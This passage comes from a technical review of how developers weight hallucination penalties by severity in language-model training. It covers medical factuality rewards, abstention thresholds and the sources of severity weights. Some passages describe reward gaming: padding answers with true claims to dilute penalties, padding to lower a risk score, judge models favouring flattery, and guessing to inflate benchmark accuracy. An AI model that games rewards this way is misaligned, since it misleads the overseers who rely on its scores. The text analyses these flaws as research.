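where $w_k$ is the weight of claim $k$, and $b_k$ is 1 if a checker that searches medical sources refuted the claim or could not confirm it, and 0 otherwise. They say that errors in core diagnostic statements will therefore cost more than errors in marginal content.

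Each claim's weight is the highest similarity between its vector representation and that of any sentence in the answer, so the weights do not measure medical harm. "The maximum dose is 4 grams a day" and "the tablets are white" would each closely match the sentence they came from and could therefore receive almost the same weight.

A model can also still reduce its penalty by padding its answer with true claims. If ten claims each have a weight of 0.9 and two are false, the penalty is 0.20. Adding ten unrelated true claims, each with a weight of 0.5, would reduce it to 0.13, which is a smaller reduction than with a plain rate.

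Checking every claim afresh would be too slow, so the system reuses earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the system may treat two claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. They rely on the grouping and weighting to limit the effect of such errors, but grouping claims by similarity could also confuse the two doses.

The factuality penalty also depends on the answer's task score, which comes from a checklist whose items have weights from −10 to 10. The system applies under 1% of the penalty when this score is below 0.75, half at 0.85 and over 99% above 0.95. This lets the model learn to reason about medicine before penalties make it cautious. But a weak answer loses almost nothing for a dangerous falsehood unless the checklist covers it.

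Factuality training reduced the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share the checker could not confirm from 3.64% to 2.07%. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate experiment, a plain hallucination penalty reduced errors about as much but lowered the HealthBench score far more. That experiment changed both the weights and the dependence on the task score, so the benefit of the weights alone is unknown.

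Dou and colleagues also compared the model's false claims with the information it appeared to have stored about the same facts. After factuality training, 44.9% of the refuted claims agreed with this stored information, a larger share than before. They conclude that training mainly stopped the model from contradicting this stored information and did not give it new knowledge. Such penalties may therefore do little to correct misconceptions the model has learned.

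### Fixed penalties for clinical failures

A psychiatric interviewing model from October 2026 has penalties that reflect severity more directly. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with GRPO on interviews with simulated patients. A larger Gemini model read each finished interview and judged it. The reward, before clipping to a fixed range, was

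$$R = 3R_{\text{clinical}} - \max_i F_i - \max_j G_j - E$$

Here $R_{\text{clinical}}$ scores clinical quality from 0 to 1, the $F_i$ penalize failures such as hallucination and unsafe treatment, the $G_j$ penalize failures such as missing a warning sign, and $E$ covers technical errors and excessive length. An interview with a clinical score of 0.7 and no failures has a reward of 2.1. A hallucination reduces it to 0.1, and an unsafe treatment reduces it to −0.9.

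Only the largest penalty in each group counts, which avoids penalizing related failures twice. So if an interview includes both an unsafe treatment and a hallucination, removing only the hallucination doesn't increase the reward. Unlike BALTO, which locates errors without grading them, this system grades errors but applies the penalty to the whole interview, so it doesn't show the model which words were at fault.

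| Failure | Penalty | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending an unsafe treatment | 3.0 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 87% |
| Hallucination | 2.0 | 46.5% | 3.1% | 93% |
| Missing a warning sign | 2.0 | 10.9% | 6.2% | 43% |
| Failing to escalate a crisis | 1.5 | 30.5% | 12.9% | 58% |
| Leaving out a critical question | 1.5 | 96.9% | 60.6% | 37% |

The hallucination and critical-question figures come from 127 simulated intake interviews, and the rest from 256 designed to provoke unsafe behavior.

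How much each error fell seems to depend more on the kind of failure than on the size of its penalty. Hallucinations and missed warning signs had the same penalty, but hallucinations fell by 93% and missed warning signs by 43%. Hallucinations and unsafe treatments, where the model says something wrong, both fell by about 90%. Failures to ask or do something fell much less, perhaps because a model can avoid a false statement by leaving it out, but has to work out which question is missing before it can ask it.

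The sizes of the penalties are also debatable. The penalty for failing to send a patient in a life-threatening crisis to emergency care is half the penalty for recommending an unsafe treatment, and smaller than the penalty for inventing a detail.

Gemini supplied both the training rewards and these measurements. In interviews where psychiatrists played the patients, independent psychiatrists found invented details in 5 of 60 with the original model and 1 of 60 with the trained one. This difference could be due to chance. Schmidgall and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, so we don't know whether equal penalties would have worked as well.

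### Graded penalties compared with equal ones

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) makes the comparison missing from the medical studies, but for models that describe images. A judge compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image and assigns every error one of three severity levels. Three versions of the training differed only in the weights for these levels. The table shows the average number of errors per caption on 160 test images.

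| Weights, mild to severe | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Steeper weights led to fewer hallucinations and more omissions. With either set of graded weights, captions had about two fewer hallucinations for each extra fact left out. This is likely because the judge usually rates a false detail as more severe than a missing one, so steeper weights make the model more cautious. If so, a separate penalty for omissions could produce part of the same effect.

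These figures count all hallucinations together, so they don't show whether the severe ones fell more than the mild ones. On a larger set of 3,000 images, with equal weights, captions averaged 0.92 more errors than Gemini 3 Pro's. The gap was 0.52 with the moderate weights and 0.86 with the steepest, so steeper weights were not always better overall.

*Don't Click That* (2026) found a larger effect when it trained web agents, which operate websites for a user, to resist deceptive pages. Removing severity weights from the reward raised the rate of fatal errors from 9.75% to 27.53%. This is strong evidence that graded penalties can matter, but the task is closer to Elkan's two-way choice, where a single ratio of penalties is enough, than to writing an answer. A reward based only on confidence kept the rate to 12.37%, so most of the benefit may be possible without severity weights.

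A severity term can also be too small to have much effect. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) adds one to DPO for models that interpret images:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \lambda S)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and $S$ is the severity of the errors in the rejected answer, from 0 to 1. The loss therefore requires a larger $\Delta$ when the rejected answer is worse, and setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary DPO. But with the reported values of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the most severe error shifts the number inside $\sigma$ by only 0.05. At the start of training, when $\Delta$ is 0, the update for that pair is therefore 2.5% larger than for a pair with $S = 0$.

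The customer support study also used graded penalties. Professional reviewers examined 674 of the agent's answers, and Stoianov and colleagues turned the recurring mistakes into checks. In training, they replaced a general score for following the rules with ten of these checks, weighted from 0.1 to 0.5. The share of answers with hallucinations fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the agent answered more often. But the checks themselves were new, so the study did not isolate the effect of the weights.

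Unlike the translation studies, this one counted serious errors directly. In a trial with real customers, reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of conversations with the final agent, 3.1% with a version trained by supervised fine-tuning, and 2.8% with a third version that also had a reward for matching the operators' style. In earlier offline tests, the style version hallucinated in 23.5% of its answers and the supervised one in 13.6%. The two sets of figures come from different conversations, but they suggest that one agent can hallucinate much more often than another without making more critical errors.

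## How should a wrong answer be priced against "I don't know"?

The penalties in the previous section depend on a checker that finds each false claim and sometimes grades it. For questions with one short answer, a developer can use a simpler scheme with three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". The developer then has to choose only one number, the penalty for a wrong answer.

### How confident a model should be before it answers

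Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-k$. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$. This is better than abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is 0%, so any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

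Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition program should reject an unclear input. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it, the program should reject an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. This is Elkan's rule with rejection added as a possible action.

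*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a group of answers, but only 80% of them are right. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the model answers under the rule and its average score is $0.8 - 9 \times 0.2 = -1$, which is worse than abstaining every time.

### Why models guess

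*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess because developers train and select them with metrics that score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

Their argument starts with pretraining. Even if the training text contained no errors, a calibrated base model would still make up some facts, because many facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

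Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but popular tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring $k$ is 0, so guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than abstaining. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than an answer with factual errors.

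In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 would reverse the ranking.

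### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose that each benchmark question state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. They write that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. If the question states the penalty, developers don't have to agree on the right one, and the same model can guess on one test and say "I don't know" on another.

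The 2026 paper tests whether this would change which models look best. The researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows GPT-5's results, where a score of 1 would mean every answer was right.

| | Accuracy, nothing stated | Score with a penalty of 1, not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, stated |
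|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| With the safeguard | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

When no penalty was stated, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Stating the penalty also helped, but less than the safeguard. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard would have scored higher by never answering.

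Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A developer could put one in the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, but would then have to choose a single threshold for very different questions.

Another objection is commercial. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports researcher Wei Xing's argument that checking confidence would raise operating costs and that frequent abstentions would drive users away. The safeguard above, for example, needs three model calls per question instead of one. Xing accepts that the added cost may be worthwhile in critical business operations, where errors are expensive. This is compatible with the proposal, which allows a low penalty for casual use and a high one elsewhere.

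### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Stating a penalty only helps if the model takes it into account. The prompts in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) stated the points for right, wrong and refused answers. The settings ranged from 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one to 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the leading models in the 2025 study refused more often as the penalty grew, but still did not always make the choices that would have maximized their score.

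*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that 11 leading models barely responded when told the penalty for a wrong answer, which was set at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On tests of mathematics, medicine and science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. In the *Nature* experiment, by contrast, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Those models were mostly newer, and the SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts, where a model may more easily detect that it lacks the answer.

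Moon's study shows that models can abstain often because of the prompt's wording rather than the stated threshold. It tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

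The models largely ignored the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a given answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037.

### Training with three rewards

If prompts are unreliable, developers can build the penalty into training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

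We can work out what this teaches. Suppose the model answers a question several times, with $c$ right answers, $w$ wrong ones and the rest abstentions. GRPO makes abstaining more likely if its reward of 0 is above the group's average, which means that $c - kw$ is negative. This happens when

$$\frac{c}{c+w} < \frac{k}{1+k}$$

So training applies Chow's rule to each question, with the model's own success rate as the probability.

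GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which removes much of the effect of the size of the penalty for wrong answers. If half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are abstentions, the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. The size matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

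Wei and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions, including CRAG. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. Abstentions make up the rest of each total.

| Training | CRAG, wrong | CRAG, right | Average of four, wrong | Average of four, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 48.8% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.3% | 50.7% | 58.9% | 41.1% |
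| Same, with "I don't know" as the target for unknown facts | 33.1% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| RLHF | 39.7% | 52.7% | 49.6% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining too | 39.5% | 60.3% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| TruthRL | 19.4% | 56.6% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by about two thirds on average compared with the untrained model, and also gave more right ones. A fairer baseline is reinforcement learning that treats abstentions as errors. Compared with that, TruthRL's rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower and its rate of right answers was 7.8 points lower. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the value of a right one.

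Without documents, the same model's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" added to the references was much less selective. With Qwen2.5 7B and no documents, it produced 11.3% wrong answers and 9.8% right ones, compared with 12.9% wrong and 18.6% right for TruthRL.

Wei and colleagues used only one penalty, so their results don't show what a larger one would do. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5 4B for each penalty and tested the copies on hard math problems.

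| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but about 25 points of right ones. If the models would otherwise have given the same answers, about 88% of those they withheld after the increase would have been right. That is just below the 91% threshold for a penalty of 10, so the models were abstaining roughly as Chow's rule prescribes. The researchers report a similar trade-off on medical questions.

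A large penalty can also make training collapse. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time. This penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 95% confidence, which a model may not reach on any puzzle early in training. Once the model abstains in every sample, it has nothing more to learn from. With a penalty of 10, the abstention rate on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell to about 10%.

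*Answer or Abstain* (2026) proves a limit on how much abstaining can improve a learner's guaranteed worst-case score. At a threshold of 50%, abstaining doesn't improve the guarantee at all. At 75% it can at most halve the shortfall from a perfect score, and at 90% it can at most reduce the shortfall to a fifth. TruthRL gained a lot with a 50% threshold, so real questions can be much more favorable than the worst case.

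### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, leave the decision to abstain until later. Their model always answers and states a confidence $q$. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. A right answer given with 80% confidence gets a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one gets −0.64. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, stating a confidence of $p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

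Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss used in likelihood training would break this property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0.

The Brier reward is closely related to Chow's rule. Suppose a program shows an answer only when the stated confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. It scores $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the scale that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this score is exactly half of $R$. Training with $R$ therefore prepares a model for every penalty at once, although only a tenth of the thresholds penalize a wrong answer by more than 9 times the reward for a right one.

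Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs. The model answered 62.1% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of wrong answers did not fall, because the model never abstains. That share falls only when a program or a reader ignores low-confidence answers.

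On six other tests, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the base model. This is a large improvement, but a 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a program that should answer only when its confidence is above 90%.

### Adapting to a new penalty

A model trained with one penalty for errors can do badly under another. On the logic puzzles, the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 when errors were not penalized and −2.36 when the penalty for each error was 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when the penalty was 20.

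They also trained one model on randomly chosen penalties, stating each one in the prompt. Its abstention rate on mathematics varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. The researchers suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

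Moon had a similar problem with supervised training. After fine-tuning on examples in which the right decision depended on the stated threshold, OLMo 3 7B did not consistently follow thresholds that were not in its training data. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test defined in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule it was trained on.

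Stated confidence is more flexible, since a program can apply any threshold without retraining the model. But Mohamadi and colleagues found that their models, which were trained for a particular penalty, scored higher than one trained in the style of Damani and colleagues whenever errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high.

The model's confidence also has to stay accurate on new questions. Moon asked models whether their own answers were correct, adjusted the resulting probabilities using labeled questions, and applied the threshold outside the model. With labels from the same questions, this method clearly beat the models' own decisions about whether to answer at a 50% threshold. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the models' own decisions at a 75% threshold.

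### A wrong dose and a wrong film date

All these training methods give every wrong answer the same penalty, whether it is a drug dose or a film's release date. A penalty high enough to stop a model from guessing doses would also make it abstain on many film questions it could probably answer. Lowering the penalty to get those answers would let the model guess doses again.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, $L$. Language models compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would have the most and least serious consequences. The researchers turned these judgements into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses for preferences.

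They also charge for refusing a question that has an answer, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. If that cost is $C$, a model should answer when

$$p \geq \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

Their main setting for $C$ is 2. If the penalty for a wrong film date is also 2, the threshold is 0, and the model should always give its best guess. If the penalty for a wrong dose is 29, the threshold is 90%.

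Half of the questions have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise, and the model should refuse those. The table compares three of the 20 models tested. The utility score runs from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

| Model | Answerable questions, right | Unanswerable questions, refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
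| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is much better than GPT-5 at answering questions but has slightly lower utility. We can't learn much about severity from this comparison, because GPT-5 would lead even if every error carried the same penalty. If we count both halves equally, GPT-5 handles 70.2% of questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. The breakdown by subject is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Gemini 3.6 Flash in subjects where the penalty for errors is small, but lost more where it is large.

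Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. In four models, it raised the share of right answers by 7 to 18 points but lowered the share of correct refusals by 9 to 24. Utility rose by about 0.03 for one model, fell by 0.06 for another and hardly changed for the other two.

UtilityBench only tests models, but a developer could use its costs as penalties in a three-valued reward when training them. Models might learn these penalties more easily than the random ones that Mohamadi and colleagues stated in their prompts, because a question usually shows whether it is about a medicine or a film. With ordinary GRPO, the different penalties would still have no effect in any group of answers that lacks one of the three outcomes.

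Like a token weight, a separate penalty for each question can't distinguish between wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that the correct dose is 5 milligrams, which is above the threshold for a penalty of 3. If the other 20% is on 6 milligrams, and the penalty for that mistake is 1, answering has an expected score of 0.6. If the other 20% is on 50 milligrams, and a patient who needs that dose would be in serious danger taking a tenth of it, the penalty might be 100. The expected score is then −19.2, and the model should abstain. To tell these cases apart, a program needs the probability of each possible mistake and the penalty for it.

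## Who decides which errors matter, and can the weights be trusted?

A developer who wants to penalize a tenfold dosing error more than a small one needs weights for those errors. So far, such weights have come from professional translators, physicians, hand-written lists of risky phrases, other language models and ordinary users' preferences.

### Severity grades from translators

In the MQM scheme, researchers fixed the weights in advance, so translators choose only between a few grades, but the translators still often disagree. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the English–German annotations from 2020 and 2021, kappa was 0.21 and 0.23 for whole segments. The study's own annotators worked in two rounds and reached between 0.26 and 0.54, depending on the language pair.

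Other calculations give higher figures. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which it describes as significantly better than agreement under simpler rating methods. Some of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends, or which category it belongs to, rather than how bad it is.

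The scheme omits the critical grade. That grade would be the most relevant to consequential falsehoods, but Freitag and colleagues expected the line between major and critical errors to be "highly subjective".

### Point values from physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has about 5,000 medical conversations written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or sending a patient to urgent care when necessary. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's points divided by the total positive points available.

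Suppose the positive criteria add up to 30 points. An answer that earns 24 of them scores 0.80. If it also recommends an unsafe drug, and a criterion deducts 8 points for that, its score falls to 0.53. But if it instead gives a dangerous dose that no criterion covers, its score stays at 0.80.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with medical and science experts who checked answers against rubrics. The models' F1 scores were 79% to 81%, about the same as the agreement between human experts. These scores measure agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion, so they don't show whether two physicians would give that criterion the same number of points.

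### Medical errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a serious mistake. They drew up a list of 13 kinds of error from the medical literature and revised it with clinicians:

- **Facts:** a wrong dose, a wrong threshold (such as a blood pressure target), a wrong treatment or invented evidence
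- **The patient's situation:** a wrong diagnosis, an unsupported additional diagnosis or a treatment that is unsafe for this patient
- **Urgency:** too little or too much
- **Missing content:** a missing step or safeguard, or a failure to ask for necessary information
- **Certainty:** overconfidence or overgeneralization

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers. Two other models selected the errors that could plausibly fit each answer. A further model, without access to the rubric, inserted one error and changed as little else as possible. A program then checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error could affect the patient's care.

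Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of the reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the answers.

Agreement was only 36% for invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and excessive urgency, but 84% for the other nine kinds of error. In one answer about hair transplants, the inserted error was an invented study that supported a correct figure. A physiotherapist thought it wouldn't change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought it could make the patient more likely to consent. Every reviewer said that the wrong doses and wrong thresholds could matter, though there were only nine examples of each.

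The researchers then scored the original and altered answers on three benchmarks, including LiveMedBench, which uses real cases from the internet, and HealthBench Professional, which uses tasks from clinicians' work.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
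| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

A serious error shouldn't improve an answer, so inconsistent grading probably explains many of the rises and some of the falls. If it causes as many falls as rises, the error itself lowered the score in only about 20% of the HealthBench pairs and about 3% of the HealthBench Professional pairs.

The next table shows HealthBench results for six kinds of error. The last column gives the share of altered answers with an error that no criterion written for that question covered.

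| Error | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 45% |
| Unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 88% |

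Wrong doses and thresholds, which every reviewer considered important, were among the errors least likely to lower the score. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer should recommend urgent care, but can't list every number an answer might get wrong. Longer rubrics did not solve this, because although scores changed more often, the extra changes were about as likely to be increases as decreases.

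The grading model made some difference. On a similar set of HealthBench answers, the score fell for 31% of pairs when GPT-4.1 graded them and 40% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. These errors were also planted, and may be easier or harder to detect than a model's own mistakes. Still, if a developer used such rubrics as training rewards, the model would often lose no reward for a wrong dose, however many points physicians would deduct.

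### Risk weights set by hand

Instead of writing criteria for each question, a developer can list risky phrases once and use the list for every answer. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed the Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score, which covers treatment instructions, warnings against a treatment, doses, advice about urgency, high-risk drugs and overconfident claims:

$$\text{RSHS}(x) = \frac{\sum_p w_p\, n(p,x)}{1 + \log(1 + |x|)}$$

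Here $n(p,x)$ indicates whether phrase $p$ appears in answer $x$, $w_p$ is its weight, and $|x|$ is the answer's length in tokens. For example, a phrase that tells someone not to seek medical care has a higher weight than one that advises urgent care. Doshi set the weights by hand from safety considerations and earlier research, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. The weights rank phrases by risk and are not estimates of actual harm.

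On 200 invented patient questions, FLAN-T5-large, a small language model by current standards, gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and advice about urgency in 34%. A smaller version gave each in about 2% of its answers. The score shows that the larger model gives more advice that people could act on, but Doshi, who designed it for comparing models, says it doesn't assess medical correctness. "Go to the emergency room" raises the score even when the patient is having a heart attack, so a model trained to lower the score could learn to leave out advice that saves lives. It could also lower the score by padding its answers. If the score uses natural logarithms, stretching an answer from 50 tokens to 200 without adding risky phrases lowers its score by 22%.

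### Language models as graders

A language model can read the whole answer and grade it according to written instructions, which makes it more flexible than a list of phrases. Farrow and colleagues had three models grade the same 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers. Any two models agreed on 85% to 90% of individual criteria, but on only 71% to 82% of the generic criteria that many questions share. Small disagreements add up because each question has about 11 criteria, and all three models agreed on whether the score fell, rose or stayed the same for just 38% of pairs.

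Models also favor some kinds of answers more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared answers that differed in one feature, such as flattery or vagueness. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models also favored vague and jargon-filled answers more than people did. Using a model's severity grades instead of human preferences may therefore only replace one set of biases with another.

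### Do ordinary preferences already reflect importance?

If people consistently reject answers with dangerous errors, preference fine-tuning already takes severity into account, and separate weights may be unnecessary. Early evidence cast doubt on whether people do this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to mark errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group to rate each text's overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

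Crowd workers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a measure similar to kappa) than about refusals (0.94). In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either assertively or cautiously, then carefully checked a sample of the texts themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive texts. Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68).

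The models in that study are now old, and harmful content was too rare to show how much raters cared about it. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analyzed 115,396 votes cast in 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much accuracy, length and other features affected users' choices.

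Accuracy mattered most. Among answers that were otherwise alike, one with an accuracy score of 7 beat one with a score of 3 in 73% of comparisons, but one with a score of 10 beat one with a score of 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer than another won 60% of the time, so extra length could more than make up for a drop in accuracy from 10 to 7. The researchers estimate that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, although mistakes by the model that scored accuracy may explain part of this.

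These estimates also show what a reward model would learn from such votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 57% win rate corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.3, while the estimated difference between a perfect answer and one with a score of 3 is 1.3. Preferences therefore contain information about how much errors matter, but mainly when answers differ greatly in accuracy. Accuracy scores also don't measure severity, since an otherwise excellent answer with one wrong digit in a dose might still get a high score.

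In effect, preference fine-tuning weights an error by how often people notice it and how much they dislike it. A clinician can read and challenge explicit weights, but even a weight of 100 has no effect on an error that nobody has marked. Asking raters about severity instead of overall quality might not help much, because assertive writing affected the error marks themselves in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

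### The same error can be harmless or dangerous

Even a perfect detector would not be enough, because the harm an error does depends on the reader. Farrow and colleagues had reviewers assess altered answers, including one to a question about a child's ear infection. The inserted error was a suggestion to use aspirin for pain. Both reviewers said this could matter, and one explained that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children. For many adults with an earache, the same suggestion would be reasonable.

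Suppose one in 20 people who get this suggestion is asking about a child. If the penalty should be 100 in that case and 0 in the others, the average is 5. A fixed weight of 5 is 20 times too low for the child and discourages good advice for everyone else.

Even the same person can judge an error differently with more information. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) found that people considered errors about color and type more severe when they had visual context.

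*Safe for Whom?* (2025) had evaluators score the safety of answers with and without information about the user. Evaluators who knew the user's circumstances saw risks that were otherwise hidden, and the gap between the two scores was largest for vulnerable users. When the prompts included details that users might realistically mention, scores for vulnerable users improved slightly, but the gap remained. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies a similar method to real conversations from four countries in the Global South, scoring each answer with and without the user's profile.

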